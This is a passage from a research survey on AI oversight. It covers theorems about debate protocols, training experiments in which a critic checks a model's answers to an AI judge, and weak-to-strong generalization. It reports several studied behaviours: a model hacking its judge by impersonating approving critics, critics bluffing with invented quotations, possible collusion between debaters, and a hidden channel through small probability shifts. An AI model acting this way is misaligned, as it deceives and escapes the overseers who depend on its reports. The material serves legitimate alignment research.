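*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops the second debater and has a single AI prove its answers to a verifier. One of its results applies when a calculation still comes out right after a small fraction of the human answers have been corrupted, a condition that Li and colleagues describe as closely related to their own. The 2023 paper's limit on K has much the same effect. Theorists have arrived at least three times at the idea that oversight works for arguments that can tolerate small errors.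 They based it on mathematics and a general sense that human judgment is fuzzy, and none of the three papers measures how well real arguments tolerate errors.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

All these theorems describe what good debaters could do, but debate is a training method, and the debaters start out not knowing how to play. A proof that Alice has a winning strategy when she tells the truth doesn't show that she can find it. In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theory had largely ignored this problem.

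Lechner and colleagues model two debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from verdicts. In each round, a new question arrives, Alice proposes an answer, the debaters argue and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers Alice proposes.

In some cases, opposing debaters can never learn, although cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a problem for debate, which relies on opposition. One possible explanation is that an opponent who only wants to win has no reason to choose the arguments that would reveal most about the judge.

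It doesn't follow that developers should train debaters to cooperate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but decided against it because the agents could collude on lies that sounded consistent. In the new model, the cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the truth, which debate training is meant to produce. The result is better evidence that the usual proofs leave something out than that cooperation would be safer.

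Lechner and colleagues also found that a few wrong verdicts can lead a learner to make many more mistakes. For some problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but if the judge is wrong in k rounds, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the supposed correct answer after each guess, a good method's error rate eventually falls to about the share of those answers that are wrong, but in debate it may never fall that far.

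Lechner and colleagues make a more basic criticism of how theorists have described superhuman AI since 2018. They expect its main advantage to come from having learned things about the world that people haven't, more than from solving extremely hard computational problems. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If they are right, theorems about PSPACE may be about the wrong kind of advantage.

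Irving and colleagues had already described the training problem in 2018. They explained that training could cycle. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why training two agents against each other should settle on the best play. Later theorists have found ways to reach equilibrium in repeated debate games, but according to Lechner and colleagues, that work assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct.

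One set of results shows that equilibrium is safe, and another shows how to reach an equilibrium. For a real system, both would have to hold for the same game with the same judge, because a safe equilibrium doesn't help if training stops somewhere else.

Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, said that UK AISI's work on debate would combine equilibrium theory with experimental evidence of what training actually produces. The institute's safety case sketch needs both. Evidence that training has reached an equilibrium is hard to get because it has to rule out better strategies that training never tried. Even if experimenters search for a better strategy and don't find one, a more capable model might.

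In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked. This depends on Bob being well trained, since a dishonest Alice could also score well against a weak Bob. The researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. They also advise experimenters to give the two debaters different jobs and to have Bob state probabilities. Much of the earlier experimental work had used debaters that differed only in who spoke first.

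### How far theory has moved towards practice

The proofs have improved most in how realistic their assumptions about computing power are. An honest debater no longer has to be able to solve any problem in PSPACE, and since 2025 it hasn't had to write out the full argument either. Without these changes, the theorems would have had little to do with language models.

The 2023 protocol allowed for people who disagree with each other. Prover-estimator debate and the October 2026 protocol take a step backwards by treating the human answer at the final step as fixed and correct. None of the protocols deals with mistakes that most people share, which polling more people would only confirm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors among the problems still to solve, and the results of Lechner and colleagues suggest that these errors could matter a good deal.

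Two other assumptions remain unmeasured. The first is stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in empirical science and legal argument, where conclusions rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. This is plausible, but their only figure for ρ comes from an idealised majority vote. The second is that an honest Alice can correctly answer every part of the argument she makes. A language model may well know that a conclusion is true without being able to defend every part of any particular argument for it.

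Even if every assumption held, the theorems would cover only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that in the 2023 protocol Alice can pass the judge information unrelated to the question by shifting her probability estimates by amounts too small to make her lose the debate. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could use this to influence the judge while still giving the right answer.

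No experiment since 2020 appears to have led theorists to change a debate theorem. They cite debates between language models from 2023 and 2024 as encouraging signs, but don't base any of their assumptions on the results. The only theorem that had to change contained an error, which other theorists found.

The 2020 debates are evidence that an experiment can redirect theory. They gave theorists the cross-examination used in 2023 and the problem behind prover-estimator debate, which led to the October 2026 protocol. Barnes's influence also lasted, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Barnes for probing the stability requirement. A defender of the theory could say that the debates influenced it as much as several experiments would. But Christiano helped write both the 2018 theorem and the 2020 report, so this is mostly evidence that theorists learned from their own experiment, not that they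 respond to the laboratories.

Experiments on stability could influence the theory fairly directly. Experimenters could collect arguments that language models actually make, for example in code reviews, change a few of the sub-answers and record how often the conclusion flips. This would give only a minimum value for ρ, because the definition covers the worst possible pattern of errors. But if that minimum were close to the number of parts in the argument, the lower bound from Li and colleagues would rule out any efficient protocol that treats human judgment as a black box. Theorists would then have to stop treating human judgment that way or look beyond debate.

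## Laboratory experiments on debate

Experimenters have mostly asked a simpler question than the theorists: does a fallible judge make better decisions after hearing two AIs argue?

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, whether debate helped judges depended largely on what the judge could see. In the usual design, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the judge had to answer a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it, while the debaters could show the judge genuine quotes. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters when the judge couldn't read the story. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton got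 more mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters, so some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to raise judges' accuracy by training the debaters, after an earlier attempt had failed.

### Google DeepMind's training study

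Debate is meant for training models, but most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. The most thorough exception is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), which tested whether a critic could stop a model from learning to fool its judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge, rather than a person, scores the answers.

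They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not itself trained. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

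In each debate, Alice solves a problem and Bob writes a critique of her solution. A single model plays both roles, with different instructions, and can reason privately before it writes. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and each player's reward is their share of the votes, so if six of the eight go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob, and in another run they based her reward on the true answers. In the debate runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

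In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that users would only see Alice's first answer, and that Bob's role is to make her training signal more accurate. They compare him to a defence attorney, who argues for the client whether or not the client is guilty. They think Bob does his job even if he lies, as long as Alice's answers improve.

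On problems held back from training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the true answers. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method closes. Here the baseline is training without Bob and the ceiling is training with the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This figure is less precise than it looks because it divides one small difference by another. Kenton and colleagues trained with the true answers only once, and the 95% interval for that result has a lower bound of 75.9%. If the real ceiling were that low, the same two-point gain would close about 66% of the gap. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate beat the baseline, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

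Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued, but with Bob it stayed near its best level. The 45% doesn't measure this difference either. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

### How the judge got worse

Without Bob, Alice learned to persuade the judge. Her solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of her solutions had such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's reports shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge hadn't changed.

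Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects.

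Suppose Alice gives 1,000 answers and 730 are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 700 of the correct answers and 70 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.74. Later it accepts 720 of the correct answers and 210 of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate has risen from 77% to 93%, although Alice still gets only 730 right, and the MCC has fallen to 0.36.

In the real experiment, the MCC fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this stability also explains the higher peak, because a judge that can still distinguish correct from incorrect answers keeps rewarding mathematics instead of persuasion. They don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge stable.

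Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better one, she learned to fool the judge faster. When she had to write her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly. The numbered steps resemble the written-out arguments in the 2023 debate theorem, but nobody told the judge which step to check.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

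In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, training rewards her right answers no more than her wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They did not limit the length of Bob's private reasoning.

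Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's finished solution before he attacks it. He also has a reason to attack correct solutions. With a perfect judge, he would lose those debates whatever he said, but with a fallible one he may win some. His standard instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training, but rarely by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

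The limit prevents players from fully explaining some subtle errors, which take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players.

They also tested whether Bob could persuade the judge of the truth. They froze Alice and used the true answers to reward Bob. He learned to label her answers right or wrong fairly well, but improved only slowly when he had to get the judge to reach the right verdict. So Bob could often recognise a wrong answer without being able to convince the judge that it was wrong. The debate theorems assume that this problem goes away once the dispute has narrowed to a simple enough question, but the experiment never narrowed the dispute.

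In a further test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its reports under 50 words. Bob then began to bluff, making up quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy considerably, nearly to the level she had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

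### Other tests of critics

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and had more trouble with the critic. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the model solved more problems after debate training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. The model may have improved despite the less reliable judge because training depends on how well answers do relative to one another. If spurious critiques cut the success rate of correct answers to 20% and of wrong ones to 5%, training would still favor correct answers.

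In its 2026 study, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, imitated training without changing any model. It used best-of-N sampling, which means drawing many answers and keeping the one that the judge rates highest. Drawing more answers selects more strongly for what the judge rates highly, as longer training would. The same method can make the critic stronger by choosing the critique that lowers the judge's rating most. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 90% chance of being right and another 80%, but the best critiques lower these to 30% and 70%. The critiques would then switch the judge's choice from the first answer to the second.

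The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judges were weaker open models. On programming problems, choosing answers by the judge's rating alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than an arbitrary one, changed accuracy by less than the margin of error. A reply from the first debater helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

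This fits poorly with the idea of debate, which depends on the two sides pushing each other to improve. The experiment was also small, with 28 questions. The full set of answers, critiques and replies took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether one critique helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answer as right or wrong, without training or selecting anything. They compared this with consultancy, in which the consultant defended its own answer and never had to argue for one it thought wrong. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. On programming and logic problems, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models and had no clear effect for two others.

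In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

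In the first version of their blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example of each outcome. In the first, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, and to reject totals that were too small. Its test let through some totals that were too small, but the judge accepted it after trying a few easy cases. The critic pointed out that the total can't be less than 2n − 1. With three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program would accept 3. The judge checked this and changed its verdict. In the second example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was zero. The judge sided with the program after writing a table that described a special case for zero that the program didn't contain.

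In a June 2026 update to that post, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and reported that debate helped in five of eight comparisons. One of those five gains disappears when debate is compared with showing the judge only the proposed answer. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 with the answer alone. Debate beat consultancy there because consultancy lowered the judge's score.

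A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this wasn't adversarial debate because the critic was free to agree. The commenter called it "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debate under training.

### People as judges

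Most of these experiments used AI judges, but human judges have weaknesses too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching study, in which people working with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Participants did best when they exchanged none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest.

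This strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the AI is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 82% (40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%), although the person catches none of the AI's errors on the questions they can't answer themselves. On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the score would fall to the AI's 70%. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on the questions about stories, where this strategy would have been little use.

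In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those who received them got 73% right, against 74% for the others, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. One participant reasoned that nothing they had found disputed the AI, so it must be correct.

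Recchia and colleagues don't claim that this counts against debate. In a preliminary experiment, they showed some people one-turn debates, and those people scored 73%, not significantly different from the AI's 75%. But they never tested debates with several turns. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports more encouraging results for people and is a reason to be careful about applying results from AI judges to human ones.

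### Why the results differ

The two training studies disagree less than they seem to. Wells and colleagues saw the critic exploit the judge, and so did Kenton and colleagues until they imposed a word limit. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve and all of which the judge could already mark well. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). A critic can give little honest help to a judge that already knows the answer, so tricking the judge may have been the easiest way left to gain reward.

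Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to improve during training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic, Bob, must train alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did about as well as an optimised one. The most likely explanation is that Arcadia used best-of-N sampling, which treats each question separately. A model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others. Kenton and colleagues found that tricks carry over more easily than mathematical skill, probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question. A frozen critic's weaknesses are also fixed. Arcadia acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to real training, although they reported those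 runs only briefly.

The studies also seem to disagree about weak judges. Elasky and colleagues found that debate failed with some of the weakest judges, while Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge gained more from extra turns. But Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts before any training, when debate has to improve the judge's accuracy to help, whereas during training it only has to slow the judge's decline. The critic's advantage can also grow during training. Kenton and colleagues' model began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so critiques may have given the judge little information at first and more later.

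Debate faces a further difficulty in mathematics. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems that were only a few months old. Finding a bad step therefore doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues describe the same limitation in their study. If the judge can't rely on Alice's reasoning, it may have to solve the problem itself, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. Debate might do better on tasks where the reasoning matters as well as the final answer, but neither group has shown this.

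### An attempt to build the theorists' protocol

Among these experiments, only *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) uses a protocol built from one of the recent theorems. Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits claims into sub-claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The questions were about long stories, and a stronger AI judged the final sub-claims.

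Training barely worked. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and in a sample debate Bob gave almost everything a probability near 50%. Alice hardly changed from the starting model, and its average reward stayed around or below zero. Some of Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, rather than to small scale. Their evidence doesn't support this. Most of their analysis concerns a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and they trained their largest model, with eight billion, for only 120 steps. If a model can't break a claim into sensible parts, experiments on it can't show whether a reward for doing so would work. Guan and Hou themselves list small models and shallow debates among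 the likely reasons for the failure.

Guan and Hou also misapplied the theorem's stability condition. They tried to reflect it by checking each final sub-claim several times and taking a majority vote, which makes the answer to a sub-claim more reliable. But stability is about how much the conclusion changes when some of those answers are wrong, which they did not measure.

### What the experiments have in common with the theorems

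Five conditions matter most when comparing the experiments with the theory. The first four come from the theorems, though not every theorem needs all of them. The last, adversarial errors, comes from the worst-case standard, which requires a method to work even when a model makes the errors that its supervisor is least likely to catch. "Ignored" means that an experiment neither met nor measured the condition.

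| Condition | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment | Elasky and colleagues | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion into sub-claims | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Met, but only in shallow debates |
| Stability | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored; checked only whether sub-claims made sense |
| Equally able players | Met, with a word limit on Bob | Met | Met | Met | Met at the start |
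| Equilibrium reached | Measured; both players stopped improving | Ignored | Met only among the sampled arguments | Ignored | Measured; not reached |
| Adversarial errors | Measured in part | Measured for the critic only | Measured for answers that fool the judge | Ignored | Ignored |

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues had no second debater, so these conditions don't apply to it.

Equal ability is the easiest condition to meet, since one model can play both sides. To test for equilibrium, Kenton and colleagues paired Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for Bob. If Alice were still improving, later versions of her would beat a given Bob more often. By this measure, Alice improved until training was about 40% complete, and Bob until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues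 had worried about in 2018.

A safety case based on debate would need this sort of evidence, but there isn't enough of it yet. Versions from nearby points in the same training run are likely to share the same blind spots. Alice and Bob also might have stopped improving only because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from.

The table's last row is the hardest to fill in. Training without Bob produced worrying errors, because Alice learned which wrong answers the judge would accept. Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. Wrong answers usually lost, so training soon overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as usual. They call this a mild test. A model that cheated on one question in 10,000 would lose almost no reward, so training might never remove the cheating, and nobody has tried this in a debate experiment. Taking eight votes wouldn't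 help much either, because they all come from the same judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and suggests that a varied panel of judges might reduce the risk.

### Tests of the theory or of a game taken from it

These experiments mostly test a game taken from the theory rather than its theorems. An experiment tests a theorem only if some possible result would count against it, or at least against one of its assumptions. If debate had failed in Google DeepMind's study, theorists could have replied that Alice never split her solution into parts, that nobody knew how stable the solution was, and that the judge could be fooled by bold type. For the same reasons, debate's success in the study only weakly supports the theorems.

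The 2018 theory covers a debate with one answer and one objection, but it assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the experiment had neither. The recent theorems deal with longer disputes, which the debaters narrow down until a person can settle what remains. In Google DeepMind's game, the debaters don't narrow the dispute and no person judges it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules and audit the results, while AI systems of one generation judge the next. A theorem about how few human judgments a debate needs has little bearing on that arrangement.

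Competition mathematics is also an unlikely source of support, because a correct solution usually depends on every step, and stability is the hardest condition for such arguments to meet.

Both experimenters and theorists are careful not to overstate how closely the experiments test the theory. Elasky and colleagues say that the theoretical analysis of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their protocol. On the theoretical side, Li and colleagues describe the studies of 2023 and 2024 as using setups "inspired by theoretical debate protocols".

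Two of Google DeepMind's measurements are relevant to the theory. The researchers checked whether Alice and Bob had stopped improving, and they found that Bob could recognise wrong answers but struggled to convince the judge. If the second result held even for simple sub-claims, it would be a serious problem for every debate theorem, because they all rely on the judge to answer the last question correctly.

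### The experimenters' reply

Experimenters can answer that the proofs leave out training, and that training decides whether debate works. The theorems give no reason to expect that Bob would overwhelm the judge with long critiques, or that a 150-word limit would stop him. Kenton and colleagues say the main benefit of debate appears only during training, so neither a proof about perfect players nor a test of untrained ones would have revealed it.

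In every setup Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried, a model that trained alone against the judge learned to hack it. They suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. If they are right, whether the game's equilibrium is honest matters less than whether the judge stays useful long enough for training to reach it. They accept the theory's condition that both AIs must try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they want to start debate training before a model has any inclination to collude.

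Some theorists agree that this is a gap, including Lechner and colleagues, who made much the same complaint in November 2026. Developers aren't waiting for theorists' proofs. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already used a method similar to debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

The reply convincingly identifies what the proofs are missing, but it doesn't show that their conditions are unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues found their word limit by trial and error, with one judge and one kind of problem. At 150 words, Bob was already becoming more aggressive and could occasionally dominate the game. A more capable Bob might do more damage in 50 words, and the experiment doesn't show how developers should change the limit as models improve. A good theorem would at least specify the conditions under which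 the method keeps working.

The smaller groups seem more interested in testing the theory than Google DeepMind. Arcadia Alignment wants to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler sub-claims, and Elasky and colleagues plan to engineer failures to test the theory behind debate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to move to tasks without clear right answers, find out whether debate reduces deception, and make the judge harder to hack, but they don't mention recursion or stability in their plans.

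## Weak-to-strong generalization: theorems that followed an experiment

Research on weak-to-strong generalization began with an experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023, and university theorists have spent the three years since then explaining it. In debate research, the theory came first, and laboratories later built looser versions of what the theorists had proposed.

### OpenAI's experiment

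Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superhuman model, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of human supervisors. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model on only those labels and, for comparison, another copy of the large model on correct labels. The performance gap in this experiment is the difference between the small model's score and the score of the copy trained on correct labels.

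The models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model could already do most of these tasks after pretraining, so that the labels would only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

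| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the best simple remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher, helped the largest students most |
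| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on chatbot conversations without preference labels added 10–20 points |

Reward modelling means predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, and companies use these predictions to train chatbots. Of the three tasks, it was the closest to real oversight and had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models.

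When the student was much larger than the teacher, it often did best partway through training and then began to learn the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

### When copying the teacher is easy

Burns and colleagues took one of their main worries from theory. They describe their setup as a way to study experimentally how to elicit latent knowledge, and they cite Christiano and colleagues' warning that a model may learn to report what a person would say instead of what it knows. They admit that their setup probably understates this danger. Future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes very well. GPT-4 had no comparable training on small models' mistakes, and larger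 students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller students did.

Burns and colleagues tested what happens when copying is trivial by adding a sentence with the teacher's answer to every question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. When the student was rewarded for confidence, the share fell from about 80% to about 5%. In a related test, they compared teachers with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. The student ignored random errors and did much better than its teacher, but it hardly improved when it could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly.

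The setup also differs from superhuman oversight because GPT-4 had probably seen many of the test questions in some form during pretraining, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. Burns and colleagues tested whether this mattered by using image models pretrained without labels. The teacher recognised 56.6% of images, the best student trained on the teacher's labels 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. Training on the teacher's labels therefore recovered 41.5% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels. This is somewhat reassuring, though recognising images is not a superhuman skill.

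Their plan for using the method also assumes that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals and doesn't deceive anyone. They list this assumption and say it isn't necessarily valid.

### Two remedies for a weak supervisor

In the same month, Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, argued that researchers should treat weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as one line of research. Radhakrishnan uses "scalable oversight" narrowly, for methods such as debate that strengthen the supervisor. Weak-to-strong methods leave the supervisor weak and try to get the student to learn the intended behavior anyway. The two can be combined. For example, a person might read a model's critiques of two answers, choose between them, and state how confident they are in the choice. Training could then use only the confident choices. The critiques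 would improve the person's judgment, and the student would have to generalize to the cases where the person was unsure.

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the OpenAI study, makes a similar argument and adds that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. The two terms have never been clearly separated, however. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* points out that OpenAI's experiment looks more like a model of the oversight problem, on which researchers could test any method, than a method itself.

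Radhakrishnan proposed judging scalable oversight and weak-to-strong methods with the same two tests. If models aren't trying to deceive their supervisors, researchers can hold back the true answers and see which method gets closest to them, as in sandwiching. If models might be deceptive, a hostile team should train copies of the model to defeat the method. Radhakrishnan didn't see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would pass the second test, but didn't think this ruled the methods out. A commenter expected that no weak-to-strong method could pass it, but that some scalable oversight methods could.

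Radhakrishnan also questioned whether researchers should be studying the jump from easy tasks to hard ones. People can check some very hard work, such as the design of secure cryptography, so developers might train a model on such work and hope that its good behaviour carries over to safety research. That would still rely on generalization, but the supervisor's labels would be good.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

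Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple bound on how well the student must do:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. All three figures are average squared differences.

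The theorem needs three conditions, none of which restricts the teacher. First, the functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable functions is also learnable. This holds when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer. Second, one function in the set must give the right answer on every input. Third, training must find the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.

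The proof is mostly geometry. The teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle in which the squared length of each side is the average squared difference between two sets of answers. The student is already as close to the teacher as the set allows, so the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher, and convexity ensures that this move stays within the set. The square of the side opposite that angle (the teacher's error) is therefore at least the sum of the other two squares (the student's error and its disagreement with the teacher).

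Suppose a teacher estimating house prices overprices large houses and houses with a 7 in the street number. The student's representation includes a house's size but nothing related to its street number, so the student will copy the first mistake and average out the second. If the street numbers account for 0.12 of the teacher's error of 0.30, the student's error will be 0.18.

The student therefore improves on its teacher because it can't learn to reproduce everything the teacher does. A student flexible enough to do so would have a disagreement of zero, and its error would stay at 0.30. The result of OpenAI's test with the teacher's answer in the question is consistent with the theorem on this point.

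Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of examples, but its bound is much looser. If the best available student has an error of 0.01, the bound grows by a term of order √0.01, or 0.1, which could cancel most of the gain in the example. A sample of 10,000 labels adds another term of about that order. The constants multiplying these terms are unknown, so the terms could be smaller or larger.

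In their own experiments, the student's improvement closely matched its disagreement with the teacher. Burns and colleagues had already noticed that students who disagreed more with their teachers improved more, so this was a precise explanation of a known pattern more than a new prediction. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification and to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training language models. They also relaxed the convexity condition by letting the student be a blend of k models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

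### Similar cases and the teacher's mistakes

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the improvement to how a student treats similar cases. In their example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match every label by putting all its weight on those two words, but it then learns nothing about other reviews.

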